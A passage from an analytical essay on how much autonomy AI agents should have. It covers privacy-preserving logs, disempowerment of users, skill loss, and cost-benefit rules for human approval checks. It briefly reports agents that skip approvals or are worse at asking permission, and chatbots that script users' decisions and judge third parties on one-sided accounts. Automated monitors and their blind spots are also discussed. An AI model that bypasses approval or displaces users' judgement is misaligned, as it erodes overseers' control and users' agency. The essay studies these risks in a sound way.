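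Minimal logging reduces the problem. The log could record the payment, the permission and the time, and identify the email behind the booking by number without copying its text. An investigator who needed the email would have to request it from the traveller's mailbox. The log could also include a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the email's text, to show whether anyone had altered the email since. The calculation should use a secret key, because otherwise someone could recover short, predictable text by trying every possibility. A date of birth within the last century, for example, has only about 36,500 possible values.

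Keeping minimal logs makes leaks harder to detect. To find out whether an agent revealed a user's diagnosis to a hotel, a reviewer has to see the message and know which details are sensitive. An automated reviewer could check messages and pass only suspicious ones to a person. This would limit what staff learn, but it would still expose everyone's messages to another system, which may make mistakes.

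Companies can also delete different parts of a log at different times. The traveller will discover a badly placed hotel within days, so the employer could delete the text of the messages soon after the trip and keep the records of the payment and authorisation for as long as it needs them for its accounts. An error in a contract may take years to surface, so the company would need to keep the related records longer. Agents' memories need time limits as well, or a diagnosis deleted from the log could remain in the agent's notes.

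Local processing keeps more information on the user's device. Tamber and colleagues mention PAPILLON, a system that controls what passes between a local model and a more powerful one in the cloud. The local model could replace names and medical details before sending a difficult itinerary to the cloud model for help. This protects the traveller from the cloud provider, but the agent could still email the diagnosis to the hotel. It's also unclear whether small local models would leak less. Fu and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, while Sharma and colleagues found that smaller models often leaked more.

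If the log stays on the traveller's device too, the traveller could alter it after a dispute begins. To prevent suspicion, they could send the employer a fingerprint of the log each evening. The employer would learn nothing about the clinic from the fingerprint, but could later use it to check that the log was unchanged. The traveller could still delete the whole log, but the employer would know it had existed.

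## Human agency: what delegation adds to people's power to act and what it takes away

Even if the traveller's agent never books the wrong hotel or reveals a secret, it still makes decisions that the traveller used to make. Whether the traveller has lost anything depends on what running one's own life requires.

Philosophers usually discuss human agency, the capacity to shape one's own life, as personal autonomy. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into agency and authenticity. Agency in this narrow sense means having real options and being able to choose among them. Authenticity means that the values and motives behind the choice are the person's own and don't come from manipulation. Human agency in the wider sense requires both.

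Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive one's own. For Frankfurt and Dworkin, people have to endorse the motive on reflection, so a smoker who hates their craving isn't acting on a motive of their own when they light up. Others also limit what a person can autonomously want, denying, for example, that anyone could autonomously choose slavery, however sincerely they wanted it.

Delegation can give people more options while weakening their understanding and judgment. Someone who reads no Portuguese can use an L4 agent to dispute a deposit with a landlord in Lisbon, which they couldn't have done alone. But the agent chooses the arguments, and the tenant learns nothing about Portuguese tenancy law. By the third letter, the tenant may believe the landlord is dishonest mainly because the agent's drafts are written as if that were true.

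In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Prunkl argues that people don't lose autonomy just because a machine works independently. If Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose whatever he wants, she keeps her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. Delegation is compatible with autonomy if it is voluntary and informed. Dependence isn't a problem in itself either, since everyone depends on electricity and on other people. Prunkl argues that the risks come mainly from how people design and use a system, and from its unpredictability.

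This seems right for one shopping trip, where Sarah knows John, sees what is in the bags and can shop for herself next week. But someone who tells an L5 agent to manage their calendar agrees once to thousands of decisions, most of which they will never see. The agent's independence therefore matters indirectly, by making consent less informed, as it does when someone connects an inbox to an agent.

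### Decisions made by default

Suppose the traveller's L5 agent declines a dinner invitation because it overlaps with a work call. That is reasonable, but the agent declines six more over the winter. By spring the friends have stopped asking, though the traveller never decided to see less of them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions, including those someone else takes on their behalf, don't match their values. The declined dinners therefore count as disempowerment if the traveller cares more about these friends than about the calls. The researchers also warn that small cases compound, because people end up in circumstances that no longer reflect what they value.

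This kind of loss hardly arises at L1 and L2. It starts at L3, because the agent asks only about choices it recognises as matters of preference, and it increases at higher levels. For example, an L4 user can refuse a hotel but may not see the eleven others that the agent rejected.

People may also stop wanting what their agent never offers. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them to illustrate how people adjust their wants to what they can get. A traveller whose agent shows only flights may lose interest in taking trains. A satisfaction survey would not detect this loss, because the traveller really is satisfied.

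### Skills that fade

People learn by acting and seeing what happens. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe acting as a form of experiment, because the result can contradict what the person expected. When an AI agent negotiates with a landlord on a tenant's behalf, the tenant misses most of these unexpected results.

Not every lost skill matters for human agency. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that few people can still navigate by the stars, but that people with satellite navigation are no less empowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgement. Forgetting how to refuse a client's unreasonable request is harmful in a way that forgetting how to fill in booking forms probably isn't. But losing even a trivial skill can matter if the agent's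 price doubles and its user can no longer manage without the agent.

Some evidence suggests that skills fade even when AI only assists. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some of their colonoscopies. After its introduction, doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

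AI can also stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without. Participants who handed the coding to the assistant did badly, while those who asked it for explanations did better. This suggests that how people use AI matters, but the subgroups were too small to be sure.

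Neither study involved a highly autonomous agent. The doctors still handled the instrument, and the programmers chose how much help to ask for. Skills can therefore suffer at L1. They probably suffer faster at L4 and L5, where people practise even less, but neither study tested this. Losing skills also makes people worse at catching an agent's mistakes, as Bainbridge argued.

### Judgement shaped by the assistant

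An assistant can change what someone thinks without taking any action. An L1 user may talk with the agent all day and read every opinion it offers about their boss or their marriage. An L5 agent that restarts crashed servers offers no such opinions, so it can leave its owner's judgement untouched, though an L5 agent that selects its owner's news could influence it. This risk depends more on what people discuss with an agent than on how much it does alone, so evidence from ordinary chatbots is relevant.

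Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, would let the assistant make moral judgements for them, or would let it take over decisions that depend on their values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential", using the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values.

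Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software development, the largest category of use.

Users mostly invited this influence. They asked what to write to a partner, apparently sent the assistant's wording unchanged, and came back to ask what to say next. They also asked whether they were in the wrong, and the assistant called other people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account.

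About 270 conversations in the sample (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot. These users still had to press "send", whereas an L5 agent would have sent the message itself.

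People also seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

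A company that trained its models on such ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to train assistants. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest made little difference to the share of disempowering answers.

People's ratings don't prove that they want to be disempowered. Someone in distress may appreciate a warm, attentive reply, and nobody knows how they would have rated an equally warm one that left the decision to them. The classification is also rough. More than 95% of the model's classifications were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a mild case could still be classified as moderate. The difference between personal and technical conversations is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

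### An early test of assistants

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 models respond when a user's agency is at stake. A language model generated 3,000 requests, 500 for each of six behaviours, and another scored the replies.

| Behaviour | What happens in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | The user leaves out a crucial fact | 24.2% |
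| Leaving the user's values alone | The user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | The user's message contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | The user asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | A student asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Keeping social boundaries | The user asks the model to be, say, their partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

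The results on learning are the most damning because the student had explicitly asked to do the work themselves, but the typical reply explained every step and then gave the answer.

Other scores depend on a debatable idea of what supports a person. Anthropic's models did best overall and best at leaving decisions to the user, but worst at leaving the user's values alone. Models from xAI did well at respecting unusual values but worst at leaving decisions to the user. A model that readily pushes back can protect someone who is about to hand over a major decision, but it can also patronise someone who sincerely holds an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes. The 468 people who scored some of the replies also disagreed with one another. Each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect.

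The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, are now more than a year old, and it isn't safe to assume that their successors do better. The newest models tested asked many more clarifying questions than most older ones, but scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for the Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for the Claude 4 models. The benchmark also covers only single replies in English, so it doesn't measure how an agent affects someone over months of use.

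### What people want to keep doing

Some activities lose much of their value if someone else does them. A letter to a grieving friend matters partly because the writer struggled to find the words. An L1 agent that drafts the letter on command removes that effort as completely as an L5 agent would, although the L1 user chose to skip it and the L5 user may not know the letter exists.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. In 15% of answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do nothing. Travel and communication were the most popular areas to delegate. Mental health was the least popular, and people refused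 any AI involvement in 32% of their answers about it.

People who worried that automation would make their life less exciting or fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. Each extra point of this worry went with 0.08 points less desired automation. Trust in the AI had an association about six times as large, with each extra point on a five-point scale going with 0.47 points more desired automation.

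Concern about privacy had no independent link with delegation, but it may still affect people's decisions to delegate. The analysis held trust in the AI and other factors constant, so if privacy concerns make people trust an agent less and therefore delegate less, it would attribute that effect to trust.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. For example, one participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. The survey only partly supports this conclusion. Among participants open to some AI involvement, who described what they wanted in their own words, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to do the task itself, and some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision. Others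 may have taken that for granted, since the question didn't mention it. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI and were judging imagined agents.

According to Wheeler and colleagues, Shao and colleagues (2025) audited 844 tasks in 104 US occupations and found that workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

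### People who feel more capable

These losses must be weighed against the gains people report. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used video diaries and long interviews at home or at work to study 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Most reported feeling more able to shape their lives. Lotte, a flight attendant, had become a DJ. Koh, whose son is autistic, had not known what to ask the clinicians but could now test whether they deserved their fees.

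These gains often mattered more to people than chatbots' mistakes. Rhonda, who runs a small business, relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. This matters for design because the people who seem most at risk of depending on an assistant may also have the fewest alternatives.

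The gains are hard to verify. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some may be illusory, or may weaken abilities that people will need later. Travis, a participant who valued help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". The researchers recruited active users, so the study largely missed people who had tried a chatbot and given up. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Few participants felt any more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself.

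The same event could count as a gain in one study and a risk in the other. Angela, who felt cut off from friends and family, credited a chatbot with helping her to leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A classifier given only the transcripts might have flagged the chatbot for judging people on her account alone and scripting major decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate. Whether Angela gained or lost power depends on two things that neither study could check: whether the partner and the manager were as she described them, and whether she would still endorse those decisions on reflection.

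### Bystanders who lose options

An agent that gives its user more power can take power from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a simulation, using a measure called empowerment:

*E* = *I*(*A*; *S′* | *S*)

Here *S* is the current state of the world, *A* is a person's next few moves, and *S′* is the state that follows. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much someone would learn about *S′* from knowing *A*. A person's empowerment is zero if the same state will follow whatever they do.

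The researchers put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares, with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by working out the user's goal and helping to reach it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had moved at random. Each row of the table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

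| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these results are less alarming than the range from 27% to 96% suggests. If the count includes every decrease, however small, about half of the layouts would show one by chance even if the assistant had no consistent effect. Most of the figures are close to half, and two are well below it. The 96% figure is far above half. An assistant pursuing the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the two came close, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way. In another layout, a bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box to free them because doing so would not have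 helped the user.

When the assistant was rewarded for both people's empowerment instead of only the user's, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of 106 layouts where the user-only version had reduced it, and didn't change significantly in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

The same mechanism can occur in real offices, though they are more complicated than a grid. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, so other teams struggle to meet. Lowering the agent's autonomy wouldn't necessarily help, because a manager can order an L1 agent to book the same rooms.

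### If a competent adult wants to delegate

If an adult understands all this and still wants an L5 agent to run their calendar, reply to their friends and choose their holidays, it seems paternalistic for a designer to insist that they stay involved.

Harm to others is the easiest ground for insisting that a manager be involved, because it isn't paternalistic. Colleagues who can never find a meeting room have a claim against the manager, whatever the manager prefers. But this justifies involving the manager only if the manager would notice the problem and care about it, and asking the colleagues might do more good.

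The objection also assumes that the person chose to delegate, and many workers didn't. The interviews in *From Tool to Agent* include bankers who had to explain software's loan decisions to customers. Giving these bankers a say wouldn't override their choice, because their employers were the ones who chose to delegate.

People may also agree to something they don't understand. John Stuart Mill thought it acceptable to seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, since they don't want to fall into the river. He thought they should be free to cross once they know the danger. Similarly, a designer could have the agent show its user every invitation it declined that month. If the user looks at the list and tells the agent to carry on, the designer no longer has this reason to interfere.

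Predicted regret is a weaker ground. People's choices in the moment can differ from those they would make on reflection. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment that recommended articles based either on what people said they actually liked to read or on what they said they would ideally read. People engaged less with the ideal recommendations but felt their time was better spent. This is a good reason to let users set their own limits in advance, such as "never answer my sister for me", but it doesn't entitle a designer to set those limits for them, particularly when so few of the Claude conversations showed regret.

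Designers have a stronger case for protecting people's ability to change their minds about delegating a task than for making them practise it. Prunkl mentions Floridi and Cowls's proposal that people should be free to decide what to delegate and, if necessary, to reverse that decision. Users can't easily go back to managing their own calendars if only the agent has a record of what they have promised to whom. Designers should therefore make agents keep records that people can read and take elsewhere, which places no burden on the user. Compulsory practice is much more intrusive, and society accepts it for pilots and surgeons mainly to protect passengers and patients.

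The hardest question is whether a designer may require people to stay involved simply because it is good for them. Philosophers who limit what a person can autonomously want might say that someone who delegates all their friendships gives up too much to be choosing autonomously. For Frankfurt and Dworkin, the choice is the person's own if that person endorses it on reflection. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* includes duties both to respect and to support a person's autonomy. These duties conflict here, because respect favours doing what the person asks and support favours keeping them able to manage without the agent.

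Designers should usually respect a competent adult's decision to delegate when the person had a real choice and the effects fall mainly on them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, even when the intentions are good. A designer who makes people write their own letters because writing is good for them does much the same thing. Such a rule would also be far harder on some people, such as those who type with an eye tracker, than on others.

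Designers still have plenty of influence, because they choose the default, and their employers may profit when people delegate more. In Wheeler's survey, people wanted to hand over an entire task in only 15% of cases, so full delegation is a poor default for most personal tasks. An agent can start by sharing the work and make it easy to hand over the rest. If someone tells it to write to a grieving friend, it could ask once whether they want to write the first line themselves, and then do as they say.

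## How to choose a level of autonomy for each kind of action

The same agent may help someone write to a grieving friend, search for flights and pay bills, and one level of autonomy is unlikely to suit all three tasks. If the traveller's agent always worked at L1, the traveller would have to request every fare search, while at L5 it would spend hundreds of euros and write to the client without asking. Designers therefore increasingly set a level for each kind of action.

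*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. Its coding agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit any job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions.

Other schemes rate the whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and puts it in the highest risk tier if any score is 3, so low scores elsewhere can't offset one dangerous ability. The traveller's agent would be in the top tier because it can make payments, but that doesn't tell us whether it should ask before comparing fares. Whole-agent ratings are useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent and how thoroughly to test it, but too coarse for deciding when it should stop and ask.

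### What matters about an action

The right level of autonomy for an action depends mainly on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, who it would harm, and whether anyone would notice it in time. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by whether an error could be undone, who it would harm, and whether the action gives someone lasting access to a system. Some errors are harder to notice than others. The traveller can see a wrong date on a ticket, but a hotel near the client's old office looks just like a good booking.

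The type of command is a poor guide to its effects. Anthropic's automatic reviewer checks the destination before code is uploaded, because sending code to a company's private store is routine but sending it to a public site would leak it. Users' own rules are often cruder. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can delete files or send data anywhere.

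### Three schemes from 2026

Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, sorted each type of IT request into one of three tiers based on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles requests in the lowest tier, such as password resets, on its own. For the next 30% of requests, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

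This scheme is simple enough for a small company, but it doesn't account for one risk of password resets. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back, but it can't undo the disclosure of whatever the impostor read in the meantime. The company would have caught this problem if it had also asked who would gain access.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a more detailed scheme for software security. It also considers how urgent an action is, whether a check exists that is independent of the agent's model, and whether an attacker could influence the information the agent acts on. The rules work roughly as follows:

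1. The agent may act alone if errors are minor and quick to undo, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence.
2. If the action fails only one of these conditions, the agent may act within limits that a person has set in advance. Someone can stop it and later audits a sample of its work. The same applies to actions too urgent for review, if they are reversible or an independent check exists.
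3. If an error would be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for review, a person approves each action.
4. If there is no independent check, and either the stakes or the exposure to attackers is high, the agent only advises.
5. People always decide on changes to the limits, replacement of the model, and the removal of safeguards.

Under these rules, one testing agent can attack an isolated copy of a system within set limits, but needs approval for each live target. The traveller's agent could search fares only within set limits, because strangers write the web pages it reads. It would need approval to buy a non-refundable ticket. The rules are less clear if the last seats will sell out within a minute. The second rule would allow the purchase if an independent program could confirm the route, date and price, but Ghanem says elsewhere that actions within the limits must be reversible.

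*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a third scheme, the "approval gate". Software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore requires approval, whereas an agent with an ordinary L4 approval list would take it without asking. This makes the gate safer, but if the designer allows too few actions automatically, the user will get too many requests.

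### When a check is worth its cost

Approval takes time, so it should prevent more harm than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *h* the harm it would do, *r* the share of bad actions that the check catches, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth its cost when

*p* × *h* × *r* > *c*

For example, if one action in 1,000 is bad and a bad action does $10,000 of harm, the average harm without checks is $10 per action. A check that takes 30 seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour costs $0.50. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, each check would prevent an average of $1.36 of harm. After 50 or more prompts, they caught only about 5%, so each check would prevent about $0.50 of harm, just enough to cover its cost.

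| Check | Harm prevented per action | Gain or loss if the check costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| A person who catches 13.6% | $1.36 | +$0.86 |
| A tired person who catches 5% | $0.50 | $0 |
| An automatic reviewer that catches 89% | $8.90 | +$8.40 |
| A person checking what the automatic reviewer let through | $0.06 | −$0.44 |
| A person who catches 13.6%, when $100 would undo the error | $0.01 | −$0.49 |

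The fourth row assumes a person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed. A second reviewer would have to catch about 45% of such commands to be worth $0.50.

The automatic reviewer's 89% may not hold for an agent's own mistakes, because the experiment used planted commands. Ghanem warns that a reviewer trained on similar data may share the agent's blind spots, and proposes comparing how often it misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. If Anthropic's reviewer missed the agent's own errors three times as often, it would catch 67% of them and still prevent $6.70 of harm per action. (The table leaves out the cost of false alarms, which would reduce the gain.)

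If someone can undo an error for $100, the average harm is only $0.10 per action, so a $0.50 check isn't worthwhile even if the reviewer is perfect. Safin and Balta recommend making actions reversible where possible by having the agent write a draft or provisional record first. The traveller's agent could reserve a fare before paying for it, if the airline allows this, but that only helps if someone notices the mistake before the purchase.

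In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent at a public body sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve each email, but dropped this step as the system became more accurate. The agent now consults an expert only when its confidence is low. This fits the rule, because errors had become rarer and whoever received a misdirected document could correct the mistake.

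### Estimating the numbers

Software can apply such a rule if someone supplies the right numbers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer decided how much of a draft to check. A full check took 27 minutes and an undetected error wasted ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile at error rates above 4.5%. When told the true rate, the reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing, and switched close to that threshold. It also caught every error it checked for. If a reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, the same 27-minute check would be worthwhile only at error rates above about 33%.

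The catch rate matters too much for designers to assume it is good. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how reliable an agent and its human reviewers can be together. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, sending them every case gives 80% reliability, however good the agent is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the catch rate by comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time.

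More checks can prevent less harm because of approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) demonstrates this in a model, though not with real reviewers. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being bad. Ten of them are risky and would each do $10,000 of harm if bad, while the other 90 would each do $100. If a reviewer sees only the ten risky actions and catches 17% of the bad ones, the checks prevent an average of $17 of harm a day and cost $5. If the reviewer sees all 100 and the catch rate falls to 10%, the checks prevent about $11 a day and cost $50.

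The chance of a bad action also changes over time. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed records of coding agents and found that recent incidents helped predict new ones. If the chance rises to one in 100 after an incident, the average harm in the example rises to $100 per action, and even a tired person's check is worth $5. An agent could therefore lose some autonomy after an error and regain it after a period of good work.

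Errors that nobody reviews can also spread to later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If *a* is that share, *h* is now the average harm from an unreviewed action when errors don't spread, and *β* measures how strongly they do, the average cost per action is

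(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*)

The cost is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), when this lies between 0 and 1. When *β* is 1.5 and the harm is roughly a third of the cost of a review, the best choice is to review about a fifth of actions, even though each review would cost more than the harm it prevents if errors didn't spread. The formula overstates the benefit of review because it leaves out the errors that reviewers miss.

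### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. At the break-even point, it treats a company spending $0.50 on a check as equivalent to a stranger losing an average of $0.50 because the company skipped the check, even though only the company chose to use the agent.

Even for willing users, whether a check is worthwhile depends on whose losses count. Suppose one in ten of the meetings that the traveller's agent moves should not have been moved, and each mistake costs the traveller €2 of time and nine colleagues €18 in total. If only the traveller's time counts, the average harm is €0.20 per meeting, so a €0.50 check isn't worthwhile. If everyone's time counts, the average harm is €2, so a €0.50 check that catches half the mistakes prevents €1 of harm and is worthwhile.

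Some losses have no obvious price. If a designer values a family's only wedding photographs at $50, the check in the example prevents less than a cent of harm, and the designer should remove it. At a value of $50,000, the check prevents $6.80 of harm and is worth keeping. The designer's choice of price therefore determines the answer, even though the calculation looks objective.

Responsibility, privacy and human agency are different because they can give people claims that don't depend on preventing errors. Someone who is refused a loan may be owed an explanation from a person with the power to reverse the decision, even if the agent's decisions are more accurate than a person's. The traveller's sister has a claim to keep her divorce private, even if revealing it would do no measurable damage. The traveller may want to decide whether to miss a friend's dinner, even if the agent would guess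 the answer correctly 99 times out of 100.

A designer can weigh these claims against the benefits of delegation, or treat them as limits that no gain in efficiency can justify crossing, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called "side constraints". Suppose an agent saves 10,000 users $1 each by forwarding whole email threads, and a stranger loses their job because one thread reveals their diagnosis. A designer who weighs the two would accept this if the stranger's loss came to less than $10,000, but one who treats the stranger's privacy as a limit would reject it no matter how many users saved money.

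Absolute limits are hard to apply to risk. Almost any email has some tiny chance of revealing something private, so an absolute ban on that risk would mean sending no emails. But a designer who accepts a one-in-a-million chance is again weighing risks against benefits. It helps to limit what the agent can access and what it may knowingly do. An agent that can't open medical records can't leak them, and a rule against knowingly sending someone's diagnosis to their employer still lets the agent send other emails.

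It therefore seems best to set limits first and then use the cost rule to choose among the remaining options. The table applies this method to the traveller's agent.

| Action | Balancing costs | Limits | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search fares | Errors cost little, so no check | Reveal nothing private to booking sites | L5 |
| Move a meeting | A check pays once colleagues' time counts | Never give a medical reason | L5 to propose a time, which colleagues can refuse |
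| Choose between a late arrival and a dawn flight | No check if the agent usually guesses right | The choice belongs to the traveller | L3 |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | A check is probably worthwhile | Stay within the employer's spending limit | L4 |
| Write to the client | A check is probably worthwhile | Include only what the client needs | L4 |
| Send the traveller's diagnosis to the employer | Allowed if it saves enough time | Forbidden unless the traveller specifically orders it | Blocked, or L1 on the traveller's order |

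Anthropic's coding agent has a similar limit. Its automatic reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, but users can still send these themselves or switch the reviewer off. Because the limit doesn't restrain the user, it can't protect the traveller's sister from a traveller who wants to reveal her secrets.

### Finding out whose values are at stake

Before setting limits, designers have to know whom the agent affects and what those people care about. They can find out through value sensitive design, a method developed by Batya Friedman and colleagues. Designers identify the people a technology affects, including those who never use it, and the values that may be at stake. They then study what these people experience and want, and examine how particular features help or hinder each value. For the traveller's agent, they would interview colleagues and clients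 as well as travellers, and might learn that clients resent automated apologies, though they don't mind automated confirmations.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 73,093 Reddit posts by users of the personal assistant OpenClaw. A language model sorted the posts by 21 values and recorded whether each post described its value as met. Posts described the value as met in 77.3% of cases when they concerned the agent operating on its own, but in only 42.8% when they concerned fair access to it. Relative to how often users mentioned each part of the system overall, they raised values unusually often when discussing the agent's costs, reach, records and approval settings, but not when discussing the underlying model. This suggests that choosing levels of autonomy and permissions well may matter as much to users as choosing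 a better model.

The method's well-known weakness is that it identifies values without ranking them. Five of the 21 values accounted for 70.8% of the posts, but the values people mention most often aren't necessarily the most important. People may complain about cost every week and never mention privacy until they lose it. The posts also came from users, so the colleagues and relatives whose emails an agent reads were barely represented. More interviews could fill that gap, but someone would still have to decide whether a colleague's privacy should outweigh a user's convenience, and give reasons for the decision.

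### Testing and certifying a level

A company that buys an agent also needs to know whether it stays within the level of autonomy its developer promises. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. Government agencies, non-profit organisations such as METR, or private companies could issue them. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it acts at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

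Other developers could use the certificates to decide which agents to combine. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, while a group of L5 agents might be hard to steer or audit. But if developers pay private issuers and can choose among them, issuers will be tempted to be lenient.

Feng and colleagues propose using the assisted evaluation described earlier to help choose the right level. A standby user gives more help each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. This can take five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level the developer expects and adjusting from there.

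However, a certificate has to show that the agent never acts above its level. An agent could complete every task in the L4 round and still occasionally skip an approval, which takes many more tests to detect. To be 95% confident that an agent skips approval less than once in 1,000 opportunities, an issuer would need to observe about 3,000 opportunities without a skip. The success rate also counts all failures equally, so a 95% rate doesn't show whether the agent failed the other tasks by misspelling a name or by deleting a database.

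A single certified level is also a poor fit for agents whose autonomy varies by action. A certificate could list a level for each kind of action, such as L5 for searches and L4 for payments. But users can change the settings. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, so a certificate for the default settings wouldn't describe those sessions.

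Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a certificate can also become invalid when the agent gets a new tool or working environment. The developer then has to reapply, though minor changes could get a faster review. Changing the model requires caution too. Safin and Balta point out that a stronger model may make it safe to move a task from L4 to L5, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks alone and worse at asking permission. Issuers will struggle to keep up if developers replace their models every few months.

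*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative in which an agent's authority depends on continuing evidence instead of a single approval. It separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may do so. If its model changed, the traveller's agent could keep its permission to book hotels but have to ask before each booking until it had built up a new record. This would respond to changes faster than a certificate could, but the company running the agent would probably collect the evidence itself. An outside body would still have to check that the company was measuring the right things and lowering the agent's level of autonomy when the results were bad.

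## Whether fully autonomous agents should be built

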